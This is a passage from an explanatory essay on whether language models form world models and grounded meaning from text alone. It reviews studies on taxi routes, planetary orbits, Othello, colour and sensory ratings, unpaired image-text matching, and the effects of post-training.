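The study doesn't test whether editing the robot's position, as the model appears to represent it, changes the program the model writes. It therefore shows less firmly than the Othello experiments that a model uses what it represents. It does add to the evidence from Code Llama that a model can learn from examples of inputs and outputs without anything built specially for that purpose.

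### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A different kind of test gave much less favourable results. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The starting points and destinations came from records of taxi rides. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

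All three networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Their most probable next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues argue that producing legal next steps is weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move over 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. To tell two boards apart, a tester may have to look hundreds of moves ahead.

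They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, exactly the same continuations are legal. The test for compression sampled 30 continuations that the network rated as plausible after one route, and checked whether it gave every turn a probability of at least 1% after the other route. The test for distinction used taxis in different situations and checked whether the network identified continuations that were legal for only one of them. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

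| Training routes | Number | Compression | Distinction | Valid trips, no detours | 10% of turns replaced at random | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 91 million | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Replacing just one turn in 100 was enough to reduce the shortest-route network's valid trips from 99% to 69%.

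Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that the networks' routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not otherwise explain a route. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had many streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. To test whether random errors could have caused this, they added such errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not random.

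The same tests gave very different results for two versions of the Othello network. The one trained on random games scored 98% on compression and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The other, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games, scored 0% on compression. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one move in ten at random, it finished only 5% of games without an illegal move. This supports Li and colleagues' main result but shows how much it depends on the training data.

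General language models had trouble with compression too. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, its judgements about whether five further statements were possible matched on all five in only 21% of cases. Even a model that judged each statement correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would pass this test only about 23% of the time. GPT-4's score is therefore compatible with a fairly good but unreliable grasp of the puzzles.

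### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about that force. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

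They then trained the network further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. These should be enough for a network that already represents Newton's law. The law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a different one for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The same search found the correct law all five times when applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

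That comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about m₂. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by revealing two force values from every test orbit, which leaves only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still produced a nonsensical law.

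In a small trial, three general models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor predictions. Each model received the positions and ten force values for each of five systems. The prompt did not label these values as forces, so the models had to infer what they were predicting.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the way the original experiment presented the data. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Each token's vector started out random, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. The trained network had only partly recovered the layout of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly represent a force that depends on distance.

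Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training examples, so that small errors would not build up. It now learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's law, they also had to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³·Δt²,

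where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that sees a long stretch of orbit can extend the curve without representing the pull. One that sees only the latest positions needs it to predict well, and Liu and colleagues found representations of the force in networks restricted in this way.

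The original network had a model of orbits good enough for its task, but it lacked Newton's model, which its training didn't require. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a system has found the cause of what it predicts. However, this failure is not a general limit on learning from sequences.

### Inside the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues drew their map from the routes the taxi network produced, so they could not tell whether its internal map was inaccurate or it was using an accurate map badly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. Linear probes also predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to with 89% accuracy.

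Editing showed that the network uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's apparent position to an intersection one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from there. It chose that move 8% of the time after an edit towards a random intersection, and never without an edit. The network also has what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the taxi still makes legal turns but rarely reaches distant places.

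The errors occur when the network misidentifies the current intersection. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a 1,600-dimensional space, but most of the differences between them lie in only about 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can activate the wrong direction, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal only at another intersection.

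This happens mostly when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such cases made up 0.1% of situations in training but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the tangled map. Forced detours also create them, because they keep pushing the taxi away from its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 52% to 69%. The improvement confirms part of their explanation, but much of the compression failure remains.

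The network also tends to represent intersections that have the same legal turns with similar directions. If it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, and it can often use the earlier part of the trip to work out its position. This helps explain why testing its next turns revealed so little.

Beckmann and colleagues' results suggest that the original conclusion still looks right for the other two networks, which lacked a coherent map of Manhattan. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% did in the one trained on routes with traffic, although both networks had a working compass.

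### What a partial world model predicts

Training on the next token rewards a network for representing whatever helps it predict the sequences in its training data, which may be the whole state of the world or only part of it. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to predict the board and found that, even when a predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves.

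Such a partial model can still be useful for other tasks. In the same study, a network first trained to predict moves learned to judge which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Vafa and colleagues also cite an analysis by the blogger jylin04 and others, which found that the Othello network computes with a "bag of heuristics", or many narrow rules. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because many narrow rules can together represent the board accurately in most positions.

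Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* quotes the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who describes the world models in language models as "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", and notes that they seem to operate alongside shallower rules. If he is right, a model's failures should follow a pattern:

- They should cluster in situations that were rare in training, even if every element is familiar. The taxi network had seen long trips and distant destinations, but hardly ever both at once.
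- They should appear when two situations allow the same next step but differ later on, since next-token training gives a network less reason to tell them apart.
- They should appear when someone asks for a fact about the world that the training task did not require, such as the force on a planet.
- More varied training should help more than a larger amount of similar training. The taxi network trained on routes with traffic had ten times as many examples as the one trained on shortest routes, but coped no better with detours.

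The Othello network succeeded on boards that cannot occur in a legal game, which it could not have done by memorising sequences alone. The navigation network failed after a few detours, so its internal model of the streets was incomplete or unreliable. These networks in general are therefore neither pure memorisers nor systems with complete and reliable internal models, and a high score on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how a network will do on unusual ones.

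Tests of large general models in 2026 found similar unevenness, although these models have also had post-training. *CivWorldBench* (2026) used 475 simulated worlds from a strategy game, which let testers record hidden information and rerun events with one thing changed. Eleven leading models read histories of the simulated games. Those that forecast events well were not consistently good at inferring what was hidden or what a change would do. They could often predict whether an effect would be positive or negative, but not how large it would be.

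In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to maintain a simulated world by updating its state as a story unfolded. The models did steadily worse as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and all of them did worst at checking what caused what.

Both benchmarks score only what the models write, so they have the same limitation as the first taxi study. A model that gives the wrong answer about a hidden army may have no representation of the army, or may have one and fail to use it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others, which found that language models formed representations from their prompts but did not always use them when needed.

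## How much of perception can be learned from words alone?

The rules of Othello make it possible to work out the whole board from a list of moves, but no such rules connect the word "red" with how red looks. However, what people have seen affects what they write, for instance that a sunset turned from orange to pink or that navy can pass for black. A learner might work out from such remarks which colours look alike without ever seeing one. Julian Michael's imaginary octopus has this kind of knowledge before it comes ashore, and several studies have tested whether real models acquire it.

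### Colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the colour words in BERT and two similar text-only models with CIELAB, a standard map of colour. CIELAB's three coordinates are lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. Abdou and colleagues placed words on the map using a study in which 51 Americans named 330 coloured chips. The position of "maroon", for example, is the average position of the chips that people called maroon. Eighteen words were common enough to use.

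If text teaches a model which colours look alike, words with similar vectors should name similar colours. Abdou and colleagues ranked pairs of colour words by how similar their vectors were and again by how similar the colours were, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relation. BERT's best layer scored 0.26. This agreement is weak, but it is unlikely to be an accident, because it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23.

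A second test produced a result that looks much more impressive, but it is a weaker guide than the first to what a model learns from text. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the vectors to the colour coordinates, and BERT's vectors explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in the real colours than in scrambled ones. However, they represented each chip by a blend of the vectors for the words people had used for it, so a chip that most people called blue and some called purple lay between the two. A linear map could therefore predict new chips fairly well just by learning an average colour for each word, even if the words' vectors were arbitrary. This may be why plain counts of neighbouring words scored 70 to 72 points on the same test.

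Larger versions of BERT generally matched the colour map better than smaller ones. Warm colours matched better than cool ones, perhaps because people more often need to talk about objects in warm colours, while blues and greens tend to be in the background. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched worse, plausibly because these phrases hardly describe how anything looks.

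### Tones, tastes and hues

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two sensations are. The models received only written descriptions, such as the hex code #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt included three pairs with people's ratings, and the researchers averaged ten answers for every new pair.

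| Sense | Model that agreed best with people | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre, such as flute or violin | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The score for consonants is better than it looks. When the researchers split the human raters in half, the two halves correlated at only 0.46 on consonants, compared with 0.90 on pitch. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The human data for pitch and consonants were also new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

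The models reproduced some fine detail. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' ratings showed the same pattern. GPT-4 also named colours differently in Russian and English. Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), and GPT-4 used both, though it drew the boundary in a different place from Russian speakers. In English it overused "turquoise", choosing it for 46 of the 330 chips, while people chose it for 15.

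Marjieh and colleagues fairly describe their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, but some of the information was in the questions. The code #FF0000 lists the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model that can read it can calculate how close two colours are. Music books explain that the higher note of an octave has twice the frequency, and GPT-4 justified its ratings by citing octaves and ratios. The models did best on the three senses that have numerical scales. Timbre, such as the sound of an oboe, has no such scale, and the models' ratings of it agreed only modestly with people's.

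### Learning the rest of a compass

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text-only model that is shown what a few words refer to can work out what others refer to. This idea is close to Michael's octopus on land.

Each world was a grid of zeros with a single 1. If the 1 was in the top right corner, the answer was "northeast". For colours, the model had to name a colour from its amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt contained solved examples for some words, such as "north" and "east", and the test used others, such as "south" and "west". The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, and their parameters did not change during the test.

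A model might have read web pages that describe such grids or list colour codes. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you will conclude that south is to the west, because you know that south is opposite north. Likewise, a model that relies on the relations between words should do as well in a rotated world as in the real one, while a model that has memorised the real answers should fail in the rotated world. In another set of worlds, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations, so knowing them should no longer help.

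| GPT-3 naming things it had not been shown | Real world | Rotated | Random | Guessing among the relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Eight compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| 367 colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Rotation made almost no difference, so memorised grids and colour tables do not explain GPT-3's success. Its accuracy was still low, at 43% even when the prompt included examples of every direction and only the grid was new. When any of its three likeliest answers counted, it got 60% of the unseen directions right. The GPT-2 models did little or no better than guessing on the directions and often produced unrelated words, while GPT-3's mistakes were usually near misses, such as "maroon" for dark red.

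The colour scores are generous because Patel and Pavlick accepted any part of the correct name ("blue" counted for "navy blue") and one of their prompts had already shown the model what blue was. The compass task is a cleaner test because "south" appeared in none of the examples.

The grids consist of characters, so GPT-3 never connected a word with anything outside text. But the experiment supports Bender's concession to Michael that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could learn a lot. GPT-3 had learned enough about how directions relate to one another that a few examples helped it place the rest, though not reliably.

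### Emotions, senses and movements

Colours and directions are unusually orderly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) examines about 4,400 ordinary words, from "flower" to "justice", which people had already rated on 18 features in large surveys. Seven features are not directly about the body, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six are sensory and measure how much people experience it by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five measure how much people experience it through actions of the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

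The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human raters, four times each. They changed one phrase, asking how much "human beings" experience something instead of how much "you" do, because the original wording produced replies that the model had no body.

For each feature, the study measured how well a model's ranking of the words matched the average human ranking. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives figures for the two OpenAI models.

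| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the seven features that do not ask about the body | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the eleven sensory and motor features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People also disagree about these ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared the models with individual people. They counted the features on which a model agreed with a person at least as well as one person agrees with another.

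| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the body (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a third analysis, the researchers considered all the features of one kind together. "Pasta" and "roses" both score high for smell, but pasta is more like noodles, which also share its look and taste. They calculated how far apart each pair of words was in a person's ratings and in a model's, then correlated the two sets of distances. For the OpenAI models, agreement was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the first seven features, but about 0.2 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. On the whole, agreement therefore falls from abstract to sensory to motor features, but most of the drop comes between sensory and motor features for the OpenAI models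 and between abstract and sensory features for the Google models.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movements than about sights, or that learning about movement requires moving. The wording of the question matters too. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience a thing with the hand or arm had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings. When the researchers checked this result against a separate survey about grasping, the correlation was 0.88, so GPT-4 was evidently much better at judging what people can grasp than the lower figure indicates.

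Other studies have mixed results. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly followed human patterns when rating how strongly words relate to each sense, although GPT-4 gave the highest possible rating for sight very often. But a model can use each rating about as often as people do and still give it to the wrong words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, and also found a large difference between people and all 21 models tested in how they ground abstract concepts.

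These ratings measure what a model can report about other people's experience, so none of them can show whether it has learned what a rose smells like. A person who had lost the sense of smell could rate "rose" correctly, and so could a text-only model trained on enough text about gardens.

### Do images make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Gemini had improved most on features related to sight. They used the human ratings to measure how closely each feature was related to sight. For example, how easy a thing is to imagine correlates with how much people experience it by sight (0.69), while taste does not (0.01). This measure accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

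This is weaker evidence for the value of images than it seems. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways, most of which OpenAI has not published. GPT-3.5 also had much more room to improve on ease of imagining (where it scored 0.26) than on pleasantness (0.90). Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's correlation with people's judgements exceeded the older models' average by about as much for colour (0.15) as for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). They attributed the gain to better training on text. Abdou and colleagues likewise found no major difference in preliminary tests of two models trained on pictures or video.

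DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text without images, is an even more awkward case. Xu and colleagues report that it performed comparably to GPT-4 and take this as support for their main conclusion. But if it also matches GPT-4 on the visual features, images cannot be necessary for that level of agreement.

GPT-3.5 is not a text-only model in Bender and Koller's sense either, because it had also learned from people's ratings of its answers. Xu and colleagues doubt that this affects their findings, since such training usually penalises a model for moving far from what it learned from text. Yet a small amount of the right feedback can change these results a great deal. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings. Before this training, the model's distances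 between English words had a correlation of only 0.19 with those in the human ratings. Its ranking of words by visual strength correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.08), although the model can process images. After training on English ratings, the correlation of distances rose to 0.72.

A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 in English, so memorising the rated words cannot explain the gain. The Dutch data covered only the senses, but that version also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. The training material was still only words and numbers. Much of what the model lacked may have been a link between what it had learned about words and the researchers' rating scale. Training on similar information in question-and-answer form helped far less, so part of the gain may also come from practice at the rating task. Taste improved only to 0.56, perhaps because most words have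 almost no association with taste, so the human ratings gave the model little to learn from.

### Matching words to photographs

In all these experiments, researchers supplied a scale, a code or a few examples. In Bender and Koller's photograph test, the model gets no such help. It must determine how many dogs are jumping in a new picture after training on text and photographs that were never linked to each other.

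Even without captions, a learner can compare distances. Suppose it has vectors for the words "horse", "cart" and "river", and has sorted its photographs into three piles of similar pictures. It cannot compare a word with a photograph directly, because the two kinds of vector come from different systems. But it can measure how far apart the words are from each other, and how far apart the piles are:

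- Horse–cart is 3, horse–river is 6, and cart–river is 8.
- Piles 1 and 2 are 5 apart, piles 1 and 3 are 8 apart, and piles 2 and 3 are 4 apart.

There are six ways to match the three words with the three piles. For each match, the learner goes through the three pairs of words, compares the distance between the two words with the distance between their piles, and squares the difference. It then adds up the three squares.

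| Horse | Cart | River | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile 2 | Pile 3 | Pile 1 | 2 |
| Pile 2 | Pile 1 | Pile 3 | 8 |
| Pile 3 | Pile 2 | Pile 1 | 14 |
| Pile 1 | Pile 2 | Pile 3 | 24 |
| Pile 3 | Pile 1 | Pile 2 | 38 |
| Pile 1 | Pile 3 | Pile 2 | 42 |

The best match puts horses in pile 2, carts in pile 3 and rivers in pile 1, although nobody has labelled any photographs. The method works only if the distances differ. If horses and carts were equally far from rivers, swapping them would leave the distances unchanged, as with the interchangeable cutlery.

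Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, applied this method to real models. If X holds the distances between N categories of image and Y those between N words, they looked for the matching π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))².

With ten categories, there are 3.6 million possible matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all. Most combinations of an image model and a language model did better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The best results came from DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled photographs. It reached 80% accuracy on one collection of photographs and matched all ten categories correctly on another.

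In that experiment, people had already sorted the photographs into categories. Schnaus and colleagues then had a program sort them into ten groups by similarity, matched the groups to the ten words, and gave every photograph its group's label. The best pair of models labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly, and the others between 27% and 45%. These results are far better than guessing but poor for a classifier. The program was also given the ten words to use, which made the task easier.

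For larger sets, the results depend heavily on the choice of categories. Matching was accurate for some groups of up to about 40, but the researchers had used the correct answers to find groups whose distances in text and in images agreed well. Some other categories have quite different neighbours in text and in images, and adding them makes the matching worse. The search also becomes impractical, because a hundred categories have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible matchings. Programs that found only a matching whose distances agreed fairly well often did little better than chance at pairing the categories correctly.

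Some of the agreement between text and images doesn't depend on what the image models have learned. In another test, Schnaus and colleagues scrambled more and more of the correct image-caption pairs. Agreement fell steadily not only for trained image models but also for an untrained network and even for raw pixels. Pictures of different animals often have green backgrounds, so they resemble each other even before a system has learned what an animal is. Extra training of the sentence encoders, meant to give similar sentences similar vectors, also contributed to the agreement.

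### Translating between vector spaces

Some systems learn a general way to convert one model's vectors into another's that also works on new items. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, in which Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp survey this work, describes a method called vec2vec, which converts vectors between text models without needing any sentence that both models have processed. It draws on a technique in which a second network is trained to distinguish converted vectors from real ones, which pushes the conversion to produce realistic vectors. The technique also requires a vector converted to the other model's format and back to match the original, which discourages the system from mixing up different sentences. The converted vectors reached a similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

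This result is impressive, but both models had learned from text, so it is weak evidence about photographs. A closer comparison is a system that matched vectors from recorded speech with vectors from writing, again without paired examples. It could then find the written word for a new recording, though less accurately than a system trained on pairs. But speech and writing are both language. A recorded sentence contains the same words in the same order as its transcript, while a photograph doesn't correspond to a written description in this way.

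### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024 that such matches occur because large models of text and images are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They found that as models grow, their vectors for text and images become more alike, and Coelho Mollo and Millière cite similar results. Huh and his colleagues call their explanation the Platonic representation hypothesis, comparing texts and images to the shadows of real things that prisoners see on a cave wall in Plato's story.

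Their mathematical argument, as Ramidi and Scharp summarise it, starts from a world made up of separate events. How much more often two events a and b occur together than by chance is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description, and each identifies the event completely. Then counting pictures gives the same value for any two events as counting descriptions. Some training methods make the similarity of two vectors approach this value. With unlimited data and large enough networks, an image model and a text model trained this way would therefore arrange their vectors identically, apart from a rotation.

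Huh et al. present their assumption about pictures and descriptions as an idealisation, and it is false. "A dog is jumping" fits millions of photographs, and freedom of speech can't be photographed at all. The argument therefore explains why the two arrangements might be similar, but gives no reason to expect them ever to be identical.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that text, images and even recordings of brain activity share some structure, but reject the claim that this structure reveals how the world fundamentally is. Drawings of dragons resemble drawings of serpents, and "dragon" occurs in similar contexts to "serpent", so text and pictures can share structure even though dragons don't exist. Many of our descriptions also depend on how we perceive things. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the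 cooled one. The colour map that BERT partly matched also depends on perception, because distances on the map measure how different two colours look to people. Ramidi and Scharp add that the shared structure could come from the algorithms, from the way human brains work, or from conditions on Earth.

These are good objections to the Platonic reading, but they do little to defend Bender and Koller. The learner in the photograph test has to find out which pictures people would call "dog", not what dogs ultimately are. A pattern that exists only because people wrote the text and took the photographs would work just as well for that.

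### What became of the photograph test?

Bender and Koller said the task was impossible because the training lacks the necessary information. That claim is now doubtful for simple categories. The distances among words and the distances among photographs are similar enough to match ten categories perfectly in the best case, and to label about half of a set of unsorted pictures correctly. Unpaired text and images therefore contain some information about which words go with which pictures.

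That is still a long way from the test. To count the jumping dogs, a learner has to find each dog in the picture, tell jumping from standing, and understand the question. Matching whole photographs to nouns does not teach the first two skills. Nobody seems to have built a system that does all this without paired data. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs are not exceptions, because their developers trained them on images together with text, which Bender and Koller's argument allows.

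A few labelled examples make the task much easier. In one experiment that Ramidi and Scharp describe, a program was given the correct pictures for about 21 words and then had to match two new words with two new pictures. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and about 90% of the time when given pictures for 83 words. No program has passed Bender and Koller's strict version of the test, which provides no links between words and pictures, but a learner may need only a few.

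## Did models improve because they stopped learning from text alone?

Today's chatbots have had far more help than the few labelled pictures a learner might need to match words with photographs. Since about 2022, developers have trained their leading models on human ratings, rewards for correct answers and captioned images as well as text, and have let them run code. Bender and Koller's argument does not cover such systems. If these additions explain most of the progress, recent models' successes are not evidence against the critics and may even support them.

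The Argument credited almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour to post-training, but its only example of a model without post-training was the tiny GPT-2. A fairer comparison tests the same model before and after post-training. It also helps to know what post-training could have taught the model about the world.

### What each addition tells the model

To train a model on human ratings, developers have it answer the same prompt several times and ask people to rank the answers. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the model to score well with that network. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this connects the model to the world, because developers tell the raters to reward truth. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is marked down because the tower is in Paris, not because the sentence is unlikely. The connection is indirect and imperfect,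 since raters mostly check facts by reading and sometimes make mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that accuracy isn't required. An animal's alarm response still represents predators even if the animal often flees from nothing, because the response's function is to detect predators. This may show that a model's internal states are about the tower, but it doesn't mean that the ratings provide much information about towers.

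A program can reward a model for correct answers without human raters. The model writes a solution y to a problem x, and the program returns a reward r(x, y) of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers among the programs that can assign the reward. The reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the solution is. It also doesn't depend on the reasoning, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards alone don't ensure that the reasoning a model writes down affects its answer. In mathematics, the program only compares two strings of characters, so the process involves no physical objects.

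Running code supplies more of what the critics said was missing. Bender and Koller counted the function from a program's inputs to its outputs as the program's meaning, and every run gives an example of that function. A model trained on the results therefore has the kind of data they had withheld, although the results provide much less information about English.

A captioned photograph pairs words with something outside language. Bender has conceded that models trained on images and text may therefore meet the 2020 definition of meaning, though only "in an extremely thin way". That description is fair, because a photograph of a coconut shows its shape and colour but not its weight, or why somebody on an island might ask for one.

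Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such thinness is a matter of degree. They imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict millions of these recordings. Its data would be much richer than captions, but it would still learn only from records of other people's contact with the world. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who connected an image model to a language model with a single linear map. Training only this map was often enough to produce accurate captions. The language model must already have contained most of what it needed to describe the scenes, and training on captioned pictures connected it to the image model.

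### The same model before and after

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human ratings. The table's other results compare models before and after training on rewards for correct answers. AIME is a hard American mathematics competition for school students, and MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems.

| Model | Added training | Test | Before | After |
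|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Human ratings | Multiple-choice exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rewards | MATH-500 | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Rewards | MATH-500 | 71.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Rewards | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rewards | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 71.0% |

Training on human ratings made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, though it greatly affects how helpful people find a model. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Ratings therefore seem to teach a model to answer the question using knowledge it already has. Comparing GPT-4's scores before and after this training isolates the effect of the ratings, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 learned from text alone,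 because GPT-4 may have learned from images before the first score.

The results for Llama and Qwen come from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), in which Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained each model directly from its base version, which had been trained only to predict text. On MATH-500, the base versions already reached most of the final scores. On AIME, training with rewards nearly doubled the smaller Qwen model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a base model that is right 10% of the time is not guessing. The base model did about as well on the 2025 problems (9.8%), which it is least likely to have seen in training, as on all four years together.

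DeepSeek's result is the best evidence that rewards matter. DeepSeek-V3 had learned from text without images, and the company then trained it on rewards without first showing it worked solutions. According to van Duijn and colleagues, useful habits of reasoning emerged during training without anyone programming them. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved more than four times as many AIME problems on one attempt as it had before the reward training. A critic can fairly say that text prediction alone had not produced a model that reliably solved such problems.

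Recent base models are also trained less exclusively on human writing than GPT-3 was. Alibaba, for example, used its earlier models to write textbooks and worked answers for Qwen3's training text. This material is still only form, so the octopus argument applies to Qwen3's base version too. But some of what that version learned from text may come indirectly from the ratings and rewards used to train the earlier models.

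### New abilities or better use of old ones?

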